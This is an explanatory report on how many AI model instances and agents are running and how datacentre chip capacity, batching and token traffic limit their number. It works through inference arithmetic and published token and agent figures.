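# How many AI instances are running, and how datacentre capacity sets their growth

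## What counts as a running AI instance

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Developers train one by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until its continuations become useful. Training a leading model takes a few months and happens once per model. Running the finished model is called inference. It happens whenever somebody asks a chatbot a question or sets a coding tool to work, and it can happen millions of times at once.

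A company needs only spare chip capacity to run another copy of a model, but it has to find another experienced engineer or spend years training one. The number of AI systems at work can therefore grow as fast as people build and power the hardware. Published figures for that number range from a few hundred thousand to a hundred million, partly because they refer to different years and partly because they measure different things.

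The word "copy" causes some of the confusion because it suggests a separate file on a disk for each user, which is not how inference works.

### How one set of weights serves many users

An AI instance is one running use of a model, with its own context, served alongside many others from shared weights. For example, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, describes how Kimi K2.6 would run on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi K2.6 is an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about one trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack would hold one copy of the weights, and hundreds of people would use it at the same time. Each person would get a separate stream of text with its own history, and each stream is an instance. Starting or ending an instance does not copy or change the weights.

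Suppose one of those people pastes in a long document and asks for a summary. Models process text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. This request has 8,000 tokens of input (about 6,000 words) and gets 1,000 tokens of output. The instance's context consists of the input and the output so far, so its length starts at 8,000 tokens and ends near 9,000.

The chips serve the request in two stages. In the first, prefill, they process all 8,000 input tokens in parallel. For each token, they store intermediate results to reuse when processing later tokens. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds, and takes up about 280 megabytes for this request. Without it, the chips would have to reprocess the whole document for each new token of the summary.

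The second stage, decode, produces the summary one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chips must move the weights it needs and the request's KV cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into the processors. Manufacturers mount HBM right beside the processor because ordinary memory is too slow. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts. A single token uses about 32 billion of the model's trillion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes. The rack's memory can move 576 terabytes a second, so moving those weights takes about 28 millionths of a second. The arithmetic takes far less time, so with only one user, most of the rack's computing power would go unused.

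Operators avoid the waste by batching requests. At each step, the chips read a block of weights once and use it for every request in the batch that needs it. The batch size is the number of instances that one system serves together. With a batch of one, each output token requires reading about 16 gigabytes. Different requests use different experts, so once the batch passes roughly 100, the chips read nearly all 500 gigabytes at every step. With a batch of 870, however, each token's share of that read is below 0.6 gigabytes, and the request's own cache adds about 0.3. In Epoch AI's idealised model of the rack, total output stops rising at about 870 requests of this length. Operators can still add more, but each request then runs more slowly. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users will accept, the 1,000-token summary takes about half a minute.

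### The unit for chips

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from a semiconductor research firm, lists 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second and a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A chip with twice that peak speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

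For example, Epoch AI's figures for the GB200 rack come to about 10 quadrillion operations a second per chip on 4-bit numbers. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so the 8-bit figure should be about 5 quadrillion, or 2.5 H100-equivalents. Many chips count for less than one H100-equivalent. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, but the world total in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) was only a little above 15 million H100-equivalents. Both totals are now well out of date.

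H100-equivalents are an imperfect unit for counting instances because they measure peak arithmetic, while decode depends mostly on how fast the chips can move data and how much cache they can hold. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as its predecessor, the GB200, and about 50% more HBM, but H100-equivalents don't count the extra memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page from November 2026, capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Assuming a fixed number of agents per H100-equivalent would have understated that year's growth in serving capacity by a factor of nearly 1.8.

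### Requests, sessions, subagents and workers

Unlike the summary above, which took a single request, an agent's task takes many. An agent is an instance, or a chain of instances, that uses tools to work through a task over many steps, such as opening files, editing code, running a test and checking the result. Each step is a new request whose input contains the history so far and the last tool's output. Between steps, there may be no active request.

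In a hypothetical one-hour session, a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a payment page fails and fix it. The agent reads and writes for 24 minutes. It spends six minutes waiting for four subagents, helpers it has launched with fresh contexts to search different parts of the code. For the other 30 minutes, the test suite is running or the programmer is reading what the agent proposes.

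| What is going on | Minutes | Requests in progress | Agent sessions | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent reads and writes | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subagents search, main agent waits | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Tests run, or the programmer reads | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the hour | 60 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

The count for this session depends on when it is taken and what is counted. At a random moment, there could be zero, one or four requests in progress. At the peak, there are five agents, including the main agent and its helpers. The number of instances is the number of requests in progress, since a stream runs on the chips only during a request. The number of concurrent agents is larger on average because it includes every agent that is active or held ready, even those waiting for a tool or a helper. The average number of concurrent agents in this session is 1.4.

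The human-equivalent worker is a unit of output, so nobody can measure it by inspecting a server. Suppose the repair would have taken a competent programmer four hours, or half of an eight-hour working day. If the programmer runs one such session a day, the agent amounts to half a worker. If sessions run back to back around the clock, 24 a day, it amounts to twelve. Both figures depend on the four-hour estimate, which in turn depends on the task and on whether the repair holds up. Converting instances into human work is a separate problem with its own evidence.

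Recorded sessions follow a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* tests how well hardware serves agents by replaying the timing of 393 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Subagents appear in 44% of them. The benchmark defines concurrency as the number of live agent clients, so a run at concurrency 50 can have more than 50 requests in progress at once. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. These sessions are heavy, though, because SemiAnalysis recorded them among its own staff and kept only those with at least 20 requests.

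Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a competing benchmark that also counts concurrent agents, but each agent places a lighter load on the system. The average request has about 27,000 tokens of input, and simulated tool calls take a median of about one second and at most five. The benchmark leaves out longer delays, such as ten-minute test runs and programmers' lunch breaks, so the number of concurrent agents stays closer to the number of requests in progress than it would in an office. A claim that a system "serves 1,000 agents" therefore means little without knowing how long their contexts are and how much of their time they spend waiting.

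Memory can limit how many agents a company keeps ready, even when few of them are writing anything. An idle session needs no computation, but if its KV cache is removed from memory, the chips have to fetch or rebuild it when the session resumes. In a model with Kimi K2.6's proportions, the cache for a 142,000-token context would take up about five gigabytes. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) ran 384 concurrent sessions of another large open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a server with Nvidia B300 chips. The server's HBM had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, which the sessions nearly filled at about 112,000 tokens each. With the older B200, there was room for only 22 million. The B300 has only 50% more HBM, but the model's weights presumably take up the same space on both, so all the extra memory can hold caches.

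### The identity behind the estimates

One equation connects the hardware to the number of instances:

> instances = chips in operation × share used for inference × tokens per second per chip × utilisation ÷ tokens per second per instance

The terms before the division sign give the number of output tokens the chips write each second. Dividing that by the speed of one instance gives the number of instances writing them. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, uses half of them for inference, and can get 5,000 tokens a second from each chip at full load. That speed is close to what Epoch AI's model gives for a GB200 with short requests, after allowing for real-world inefficiency. If the chips run at half of full load on average and each instance writes 50 tokens a second, the company is running 1,000 × 0.5 × 5,000 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 25,000 instances.

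That figure is use, the number of instances actually running. Capacity is the number the same chips could run at full utilisation, which is 50,000. Much confusion in public discussion comes from quoting a capacity figure as though all those instances were running.

The factors come from different kinds of evidence. Sales records give the number of chips, and surveys of datacentres and their power supply show how many are switched on. The share used for inference has to come from estimates of how developers divide their hardware between research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five leading developers. Benchmarks and hardware models supply the tokens per second per chip. The speed of one instance is the easiest to observe, since anyone with an account can time it. Epoch AI's spot checks in spring 2026 found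 roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second for leading models.

Utilisation is the hardest factor to find, because companies rarely publish it. If a company discloses how many tokens it serves, dividing the rate of output tokens by the speed of an instance gives the number of instances in use, without any data on the chips. Comparing that number with capacity gives utilisation. A projection for later years has to update each factor: the number of chips with manufacturing and construction, utilisation with demand, and tokens per chip with better hardware and software. What an instance can accomplish is not part of the identity, but it affects demand and determines how much human work the instances are equivalent to.

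Two of the factors, a chip's total output and the speed each user receives, trade off against each other. SemiAnalysis measured the GB200 on Kimi models at 8,980 tokens a second per chip when each user received 64 tokens a second. When each user received 141, a little more than double, output per chip fell to 733, about a twelfth of the earlier figure. Combining the throughput from one end of that curve with the speed from the other gives a number of instances that no real system could run.

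Context length matters even more, though it does not appear in the equation. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million if every request had 128,000. The same fortyfold drop, with no change in hardware or model, would reduce the 25,000 instances run by the company with 1,000 chips to 625.

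A simpler mistake is to mix input and output tokens. Throughput and speed must both count only output tokens, and the speed must be an average over the whole request, including the wait for prefill. Many published totals add input and output together. In SemiAnalysis' median request, the agent reads 320 tokens for every one it writes, so dividing such a total by writing speed would overstate the number of instances by a factor of about 300.

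The result is the number of requests in progress. Dividing it by the average number of requests in progress per session gives the number of open sessions. If agents averaged 0.8, like the one with the payment page, 25,000 instances would correspond to about 31,000 open sessions.

### The argument from training chips

The first well-known estimates took a shortcut by working out how many instances a model's training chips could run. Training requires a very large number of chips, which are free once it ends, and running one instance takes only a tiny fraction of them. The most quoted version of this estimate comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful future model could be "repurposed to run millions of instances of it", each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and tied the number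 to the size of computing clusters expected by about 2027. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had earlier made this calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He assumed that its training took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, so the chips sustained about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, or 10¹² for a model of the size he assumed. The same chips could therefore generate three million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

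The size of the model hardly matters here. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, and running takes about two per weight for each token of output. When one divides the first by the second, the weights cancel:

> copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)

With Davidson's implied 10 trillion training tokens, this gives 300,000 again. He expected the number to climb because he assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text. Producing a token would then take ten times as much computation, but training would need a hundred times as many chips, so the number of copies would rise tenfold with each generation, to three million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

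Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a higher estimate in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that the cost per token would stay roughly flat as models improved, and estimated that many millions of systems would be running, "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents". Human-equivalents are a different unit from Amodei's, and Davidson uses 10 tokens a second both as the speed of a copy and as a stand-in for a person.

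In terms of the identity, the shortcut sets the number of chips to those used in one training run and the share used for inference to one, and it assumes that chips do arithmetic as steadily when serving users as when training. The last assumption is weak because decode depends on memory, and Davidson's calculation leaves out prefill and long contexts, which make up most of an agent's requests. The shortcut also undercounts chips, since a large developer has many more than a single training run occupies. The argument does establish that the number of instances is large and tends to grow with the scale of training. As estimates of today's population, the figures are out of date, since Davidson's starts from a 2023 model and Amodei's relies on clusters that were still a forecast when he wrote. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, repeats his claim almost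 word for word, again giving "millions of instances" and a date of about 2027. The essay also likens such a system to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, as Fortune (2026) reported, but that figure refers to human-equivalents rather than instances.

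## Counting the instances in use from token traffic

The training-chip argument estimates how many instances the hardware could run. Nobody publishes a count of the instances that are running, but some large providers publish the total number of tokens they process. Estimating the number of instances from that total also requires the share of tokens that models write rather than read, and the speed at which one instance writes. These two inputs aren't public and are mostly assumed, and the choice of the written share alone can change the estimate by a factor of more than 30.

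### The published totals

Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across its products in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* (2026), a keynote from its developer conference. Traffic therefore grew almost fiftyfold in the first year and about sevenfold in the second, reaching about 1.2 billion tokens a second. Google's *Q3 earnings call* gives two totals in between, 980 trillion a month announced in July 2025 and more than 1.3 quadrillion by that October. Much of the early growth came between February and April 2025, when the monthly total tripled, according to Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*, a blog post that reads values off Google's chart.

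The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than real usage. This is a problem for estimating the number of users, since a model that reasons at length may write thousands of tokens to answer one question. It matters less for counting instances, because an instance is running while it reasons. A bigger problem for that count is that Google's total covers all kinds of media, as Interconnects points out. A model that reads a video takes in many tokens and may write only a sentence.

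Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also gives a quarterly figure for traffic through the company's APIs, which outside developers and companies use to access its models. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, put it at more than 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put it at about 22 billion in July and said Google was still short of supply. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported nearly 32 billion by late October. In May, when Google reported both API and total traffic, the APIs carried 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of the total. The rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as the Gemini app and the summaries in Search.

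Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that worldwide traffic is about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is 5 billion tokens a second, four times Google's flow. *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, by the economist DeLong, reports the newsletter's estimate that users spent about $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Together, the two estimates imply an average price of 75 cents per million tokens. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, so the lower average is plausible if models read much more than they write and much of the use is free. However, both estimates come from Exponential View, so this comparison only tests whether they are consistent with each other.

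Official figures for China are of the same order of magnitude as Google's. Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, said in March 2026 that daily use had risen from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion that month. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, noted that no independent data was available to check this. The agency's figures are at least consistent with each other. Its total for 2025, 21.1 quadrillion tokens according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), averages 58 trillion a day, which is believable for a year that ended at 100 trillion.

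TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a newer figure for China, more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June, that is harder to accept. For this to be right, use would have had to more than triple in three months, after growing by about 40% in the previous three, and China alone would have been processing more tokens than Exponential View's total for the world. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) describes an official report from November that still uses the March figure. The 500 trillion may include traffic that the earlier series left out, or the world estimate may be too low.

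Public figures for OpenAI and Microsoft are sparser. *State of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts OpenAI's entire API at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, a figure that excludes ChatGPT. For Microsoft, *We processed over 100t tokens this quarter, up 5x year over year*, by the investor Tunguz, quotes an April 2025 statement that includes a record month of 50 trillion tokens. That figure is too old to describe current use. Epoch AI reports that Meta's staff alone have since used 60 trillion tokens in a month.

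| Flow | Date | Published figure | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Exponential View's estimate | Early 2026 | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 5 billion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1.2 billion |
| Google, APIs only | October 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 530 million |
| China, National Data Administration | March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 1.6 billion |
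| China, TechNode | June 2026 | 500 trillion a day | 5.8 billion |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion a day | 100 million |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | 50 trillion a month | 19 million |

### From tokens to running instances

Most published totals either combine input and output or leave the matter unstated. To get from a combined total to instances, one first has to separate out the tokens that models write:

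> instances = total tokens per second ÷ (1 + input tokens per output token) ÷ output tokens per second per instance

The world estimate is 5 billion tokens a second. If there are 8 input tokens for every output token, one token in nine is output, or about 560 million a second. If each instance writes 35 tokens a second, about 16 million instances are running. The input ratio and the writing speed are both assumptions, and nobody has measured the number of instances.

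The ratio of 8 to 1 comes from Epoch AI, which based it on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. The average request there had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Other ratios are equally defensible. Tunguz assumed 20 to 1. Epoch AI uses 25 to 1 for typical coding agents and 128 to 1 for long coding sessions, and the median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions had a ratio of 320 to 1. The table applies four of these ratios to the same 5 billion tokens, at speeds across the range that Epoch AI found for leading models.

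| Input tokens per output token | Output tokens per second | Instances at 30 tokens/s | Instances at 35 tokens/s | Instances at 60 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 560 million | 19 million | 16 million | 9.3 million |
| 25 | 190 million | 6.4 million | 5.5 million | 3.2 million |
| 128 | 39 million | 1.3 million | 1.1 million | 650,000 |
| 320 | 16 million | 520,000 | 450,000 | 260,000 |

Speed changes the result by a factor of two and the ratio changes it by a factor of 36, so better data on the ratio would help far more than a more precise total. All these figures are averages over a quarter, including nights and weekends, so the number running at a busy hour must be higher.

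The same calculation works for a single company. Meta's staff use 60 trillion tokens a month, or about 23 million a second. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's ratio of input to output tokens is 25 to 1, which gives about 890,000 output tokens a second. If each instance produces 35 tokens a second, that is about 25,000 running instances. Meta has 85,000 employees, so it averages about 0.3 running instances per employee around the clock.

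The world total dates from early 2026 and is probably too low for the end of the year. Google's API traffic doubled between April and October. If the world's traffic did the same, it reached about 10 billion tokens a second, and every instance count in the table doubles. But agents' share of traffic has also been growing, which raises the ratio, so the number of running instances could have fallen even as traffic doubled. Ten billion tokens a second at 25 to 1 gives 11 million instances, while 5 billion at 8 to 1 gives 16 million.

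### Why agents add more tokens than instances

OpenRouter counts traffic from agents and people separately. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These are seven-day averages, presumably of daily totals. Agents overtook people in February. By August, agent traffic had grown fourteenfold and human traffic 2.8-fold, so both must have been near half a trillion tokens in February.

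OpenRouter can't see whether a person or an agent sent a request, so it infers this from behaviour. It scores each API key, the code that identifies a customer's program, on seven signals, including how often requests call tools, how many turns a conversation has and how long the gaps are. It then labels each key agentic, human or mixed. Mixed traffic grew 4.7-fold over the same months, and the size of the agents' lead depends on how one divides that traffic between agents and humans.

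A fivefold lead in tokens doesn't imply a fivefold lead in instances, because an agent sends its history again with every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step it writes 400 tokens and gets 600 back from a tool, so the history grows by 1,000. Over 100 steps, its requests contain 5.95 million input tokens, or about 149 for each of the 40,000 tokens it writes. Only 109,000 of those input tokens are new, and the model has already processed the other 98% in earlier steps.

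At 35 tokens a second, the instance takes 19 minutes to write its output. Dividing the full traffic of six million tokens by 35 would instead give a running time of nearly two days.

Most tokens in real agent traffic are also re-read text. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter come from cached prompts, and a call-centre consultancy found that 96% of the input in its own use of Claude Code was old conversation. The KV cache avoids most of the computation of re-reading, but the tokens still appear in the totals. Excluding them would reduce the agents' 7.3 trillion tokens to at most 1.1 trillion, which is less than the human total, though that total must also include some cached tokens.

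OpenRouter's split can be used to refine the world estimate. Agents account for 84% of its tokens, leaving out the mixed class. Suppose the same share held for the world's 5 billion tokens a second, with 128 input tokens per output token for agents and 8 for people. Instances working for agents would then write about 33 million tokens a second, and those working for people about 89 million. At 35 tokens a second each, that makes 930,000 instances for agents and 2.6 million for people, or 3.5 million altogether, so agents would account for 84% of the traffic but only about a quarter of the instances.

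However, OpenRouter's traffic is a poor guide to the world's. Its agent and human traffic together come to about 2% of Exponential View's total. Its customers are developers who want to switch between models, and their choices differ from the general public's. Chinese models led American ones there for 13 consecutive weeks up to late July 2026 and held the top five places, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), an article for Korean readers on China's token economy. Andreessen Horowitz, which has publicised the agent figures, is an investor in OpenRouter.

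OpenRouter's data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT or read a summary in Google Search, so the agents' share of world traffic is probably well below 84%, and 3.5 million instances is probably too low for early 2026. The 16 million figure is probably too high, because it treats all traffic as short requests.

The upper figure may also include too many instances for search summaries. Google's own products, without the APIs, process about 900 million tokens a second. With eight input tokens for each output token and an output speed of 35 tokens a second, they account for nearly 3 million of the 16 million instances. But a company that writes summaries for a large share of all searches has good reason to use a small, fast model. At 200 tokens a second, the same output needs only 500,000 instances, each lasting a few seconds. These are running instances by definition, but they do very different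 amounts of work from the coding agents counted in the same total.

### What the laboratories report about their own agents

Some AI companies have begun to count agents directly. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as "over 30,000". The count covers only that platform and excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers.

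These 30,000 agents run concurrently, but they probably use fewer than 30,000 instances. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, according to Mint. If all of them came from these agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. The median request in SemiAnalysis' sessions has 444 output tokens, which take 13 seconds to write at 35 tokens a second. If each decision took one such request, about 5,000 instances would be writing at any moment while the other agents waited for tools, experiments or people. The real number could be quite different, since Anthropic's models may write much more per decision.

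Another estimate of token use per agent comes from outside the big internal platforms. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, ran 100 instances of OpenAI's coding agent Codex for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. If they ran continuously, each agent averaged one request of about 79,000 tokens every 34 seconds, or 2,300 tokens a second.

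At that rate, all the agentic traffic on OpenRouter in August would come from about 36,000 agents, not many more than Anthropic had on one internal platform. Steinberger's agents were unusually busy, so the real number on OpenRouter is probably higher. Still, the comparison shows that estimates based on what providers sell to customers could miss a lot of activity.

OpenAI measures how long agents run instead of how many there are. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday means eight hours, so each researcher's agents ran for an average of about 25 hours per working day. That is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running day and night. Use varies widely, with some researchers running four or more agents at once, and OpenAI says its data cover most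 but not all use. The figure also includes time that agents spend failing at tasks, so it doesn't measure how much work they complete.

Spending at OpenAI has risen even faster than running time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI fitted trend lines whose slope can change at certain dates, so this rate describes only the latest period. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median researcher's usage was worth more than $600 a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, read the median off OpenAI's chart as near zero in February, about $150 in June and only slightly more in July.

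The number of agents probably hasn't doubled every month. OpenAI says that total agent running time was below total human labour before June. If it passed that level around the start of June, it roughly tripled by mid-August, doubling about every six or seven weeks. Some of the extra spending must therefore have gone on more tokens per hour or a more expensive model. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Growth among a few hundred or thousand researchers with generous access to the newest models is a poor guide to growth elsewhere.

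### Agents that exist only on paper

Many of the large numbers that vendors publish don't measure how many agents are running. Pichai reported nearly 70 million downloads of Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of programming tools for building agents, but a developer may download it dozens of times without finishing an agent, or download it once and run thousands. An agent that a company has configured is essentially a stored set of instructions with a list of permitted tools. It needs no chips and doesn't add to the number of instances until something starts it.

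Token sales can mislead in a similar way. During a Chinese shopping festival in November 2026, a livestreamer and an Alibaba executive sold 100,000 monthly memberships of an AI office tool in half an hour. Global Times equates these memberships to about 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million per member. One of Steinberger's agents would use 20 million tokens in less than two and a half hours, and some members will use hardly any of theirs.

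Even figures for actual token use can lead readers to overestimate the number of agents. Pichai said that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. At the per-agent rate of Steinberger's fleet, a trillion tokens would keep about 14 agents running for a year.

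## Estimating how many agents the installed chips could run

Token traffic gives a rough count of the instances in use. Estimating how many the hardware could run requires working out how many output tokens a second the chips can produce. In May 2026, Epoch AI published such a calculation for Kimi K2.6 running on every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025. At 35 tokens a second per instance, its results correspond to between 14 million and 570 million instances, depending on request length.

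A second estimate, from October 2026, is that the chips manufacturers will ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on leading models, or nearly two billion on a cheaper one.

### How long a rack takes to serve a batch

Serving a request takes arithmetic in the processors and data movement between the processors and memory. Chips can do both at once, so Epoch AI assumes that the slower of the two sets the time:

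> time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

A rack of 72 GB200 chips can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and move 576 terabytes a second. Suppose it serves a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In prefill, the number of operations for each input token is:

> 2 × active weights + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

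The formula has a factor of 2 because each of the 32 billion weights that a token uses needs one multiplication and one addition. The rest of the formula covers attention, in which the model compares a token with the tokens before it, using the keys and values in the KV cache. Each layer of the model repeats this comparison in many parallel units, called heads.

Multiplying 8,000 tokens through the weights takes 512 trillion operations, which the rack completes in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention runs in slower 8-bit arithmetic and brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request.

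Prefill spends much less time moving data. The rack reads the 500 gigabytes of weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. It also writes a 280-megabyte cache for each request, which takes 0.0005 milliseconds. With 100 requests, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds and the data movement about one, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limits decode. The rack writes 1,000 output tokens in 1,000 steps and has to read the weights again at every step. Over the whole answer, this takes 868 milliseconds, however many requests share the batch. The rack must also read each request's cache at every step, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request. The arithmetic takes no longer than these reads because each step handles only one new token per request.

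Kimi K2.6 eases this limit with multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values so that there is less cache to read. Attention during decode then takes three to four times as many operations as in an ordinary model of the same shape, but this is worthwhile as long as the processors would otherwise be waiting for data.

### Why output stops rising

If the rack finished prefill before it started decode, its memory would be mostly idle in one stage and its processors in the other. Operators avoid this with chunked prefill, which means splitting the next batch's input into pieces and processing them while the current batch is in decode. The arithmetic of both stages then overlaps with the data movement of both stages:

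> milliseconds per batch = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B)
>
> output tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ seconds per batch

The table applies these two formulas to batches of different sizes.

| Requests in batch | Arithmetic, seconds | Data movement, seconds | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
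| 400 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 1.87 | 667,000 | 330 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 | 10.4 | 667,000 | 35 |

The rack's output per second rises with batch size until about 870 requests, when the arithmetic takes as long as the data movement. Beyond that, each extra request adds 1,000 tokens and 1.5 milliseconds of work, so output per second stays the same and every request slows down.

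These numbers are approximate. In its fuller calculation, where attention overlaps less perfectly with the other work, Epoch AI gives the rack's maximum as 610,000 tokens a second in one passage and 640,000 in another. It also says the decode arithmetic takes 0.3 milliseconds per request but uses 0.5 in the formula. With 0.3, output would level off at about 1,090 requests instead of 870.

An operator who accepts 35 tokens a second for each user can run about 19,000 requests at once, as in the last row. Their caches would take up 5.3 terabytes, which fits in the rack's 13.4 terabytes of HBM. Dividing total output by the slowest acceptable speed therefore gives a ceiling on the number of instances.

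With 25,000 input tokens, output levels off at a batch of only about 130. Reading the weights still takes 869 milliseconds, but each request needs much more arithmetic. At 8,000 tokens, each request adds 1 millisecond more arithmetic than data movement, so it takes 869 requests to offset the time spent reading weights. If 130 requests are enough at 25,000 tokens, that difference must be nearly 7 milliseconds per request.

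In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all of them in one pass. When the predictions are right, the rack produces several tokens each time it reads the weights. At a fixed batch size, this roughly triples decode output but raises total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill. It only helps while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, so it lets the rack approach its maximum output with a smaller batch but does little to raise that maximum.

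### From one rack to the world's stock

Epoch AI compared this theory with 111 benchmark runs by SemiAnalysis on Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, and found that the theory overestimated speed by a factor of five on average. Epoch AI brought the theory into line with the measurements by assuming that processors achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed, memory achieves 30% of its peak bandwidth, and every step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The 30% is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it also accounts for the time that chips spend exchanging data with each other.

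With these corrections, the rack's maximum falls from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The drop is much smaller than fivefold because arithmetic sets the maximum, and the correction to arithmetic is the smaller one. The delay has more effect on the speed of each request. At 5 milliseconds a step, no request can exceed 200 tokens a second without speculative decoding, which rules out the speeds in the upper rows of the table. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because even the largest benchmark run fell well short of a full rack's output.

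By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, containing 3.4 million chips in total. A GB300 rack has more memory than a GB200 rack and 50% more 4-bit computing power. Scaling up to all 48,000 racks gives the following upper limits.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens/s | Instances per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
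| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

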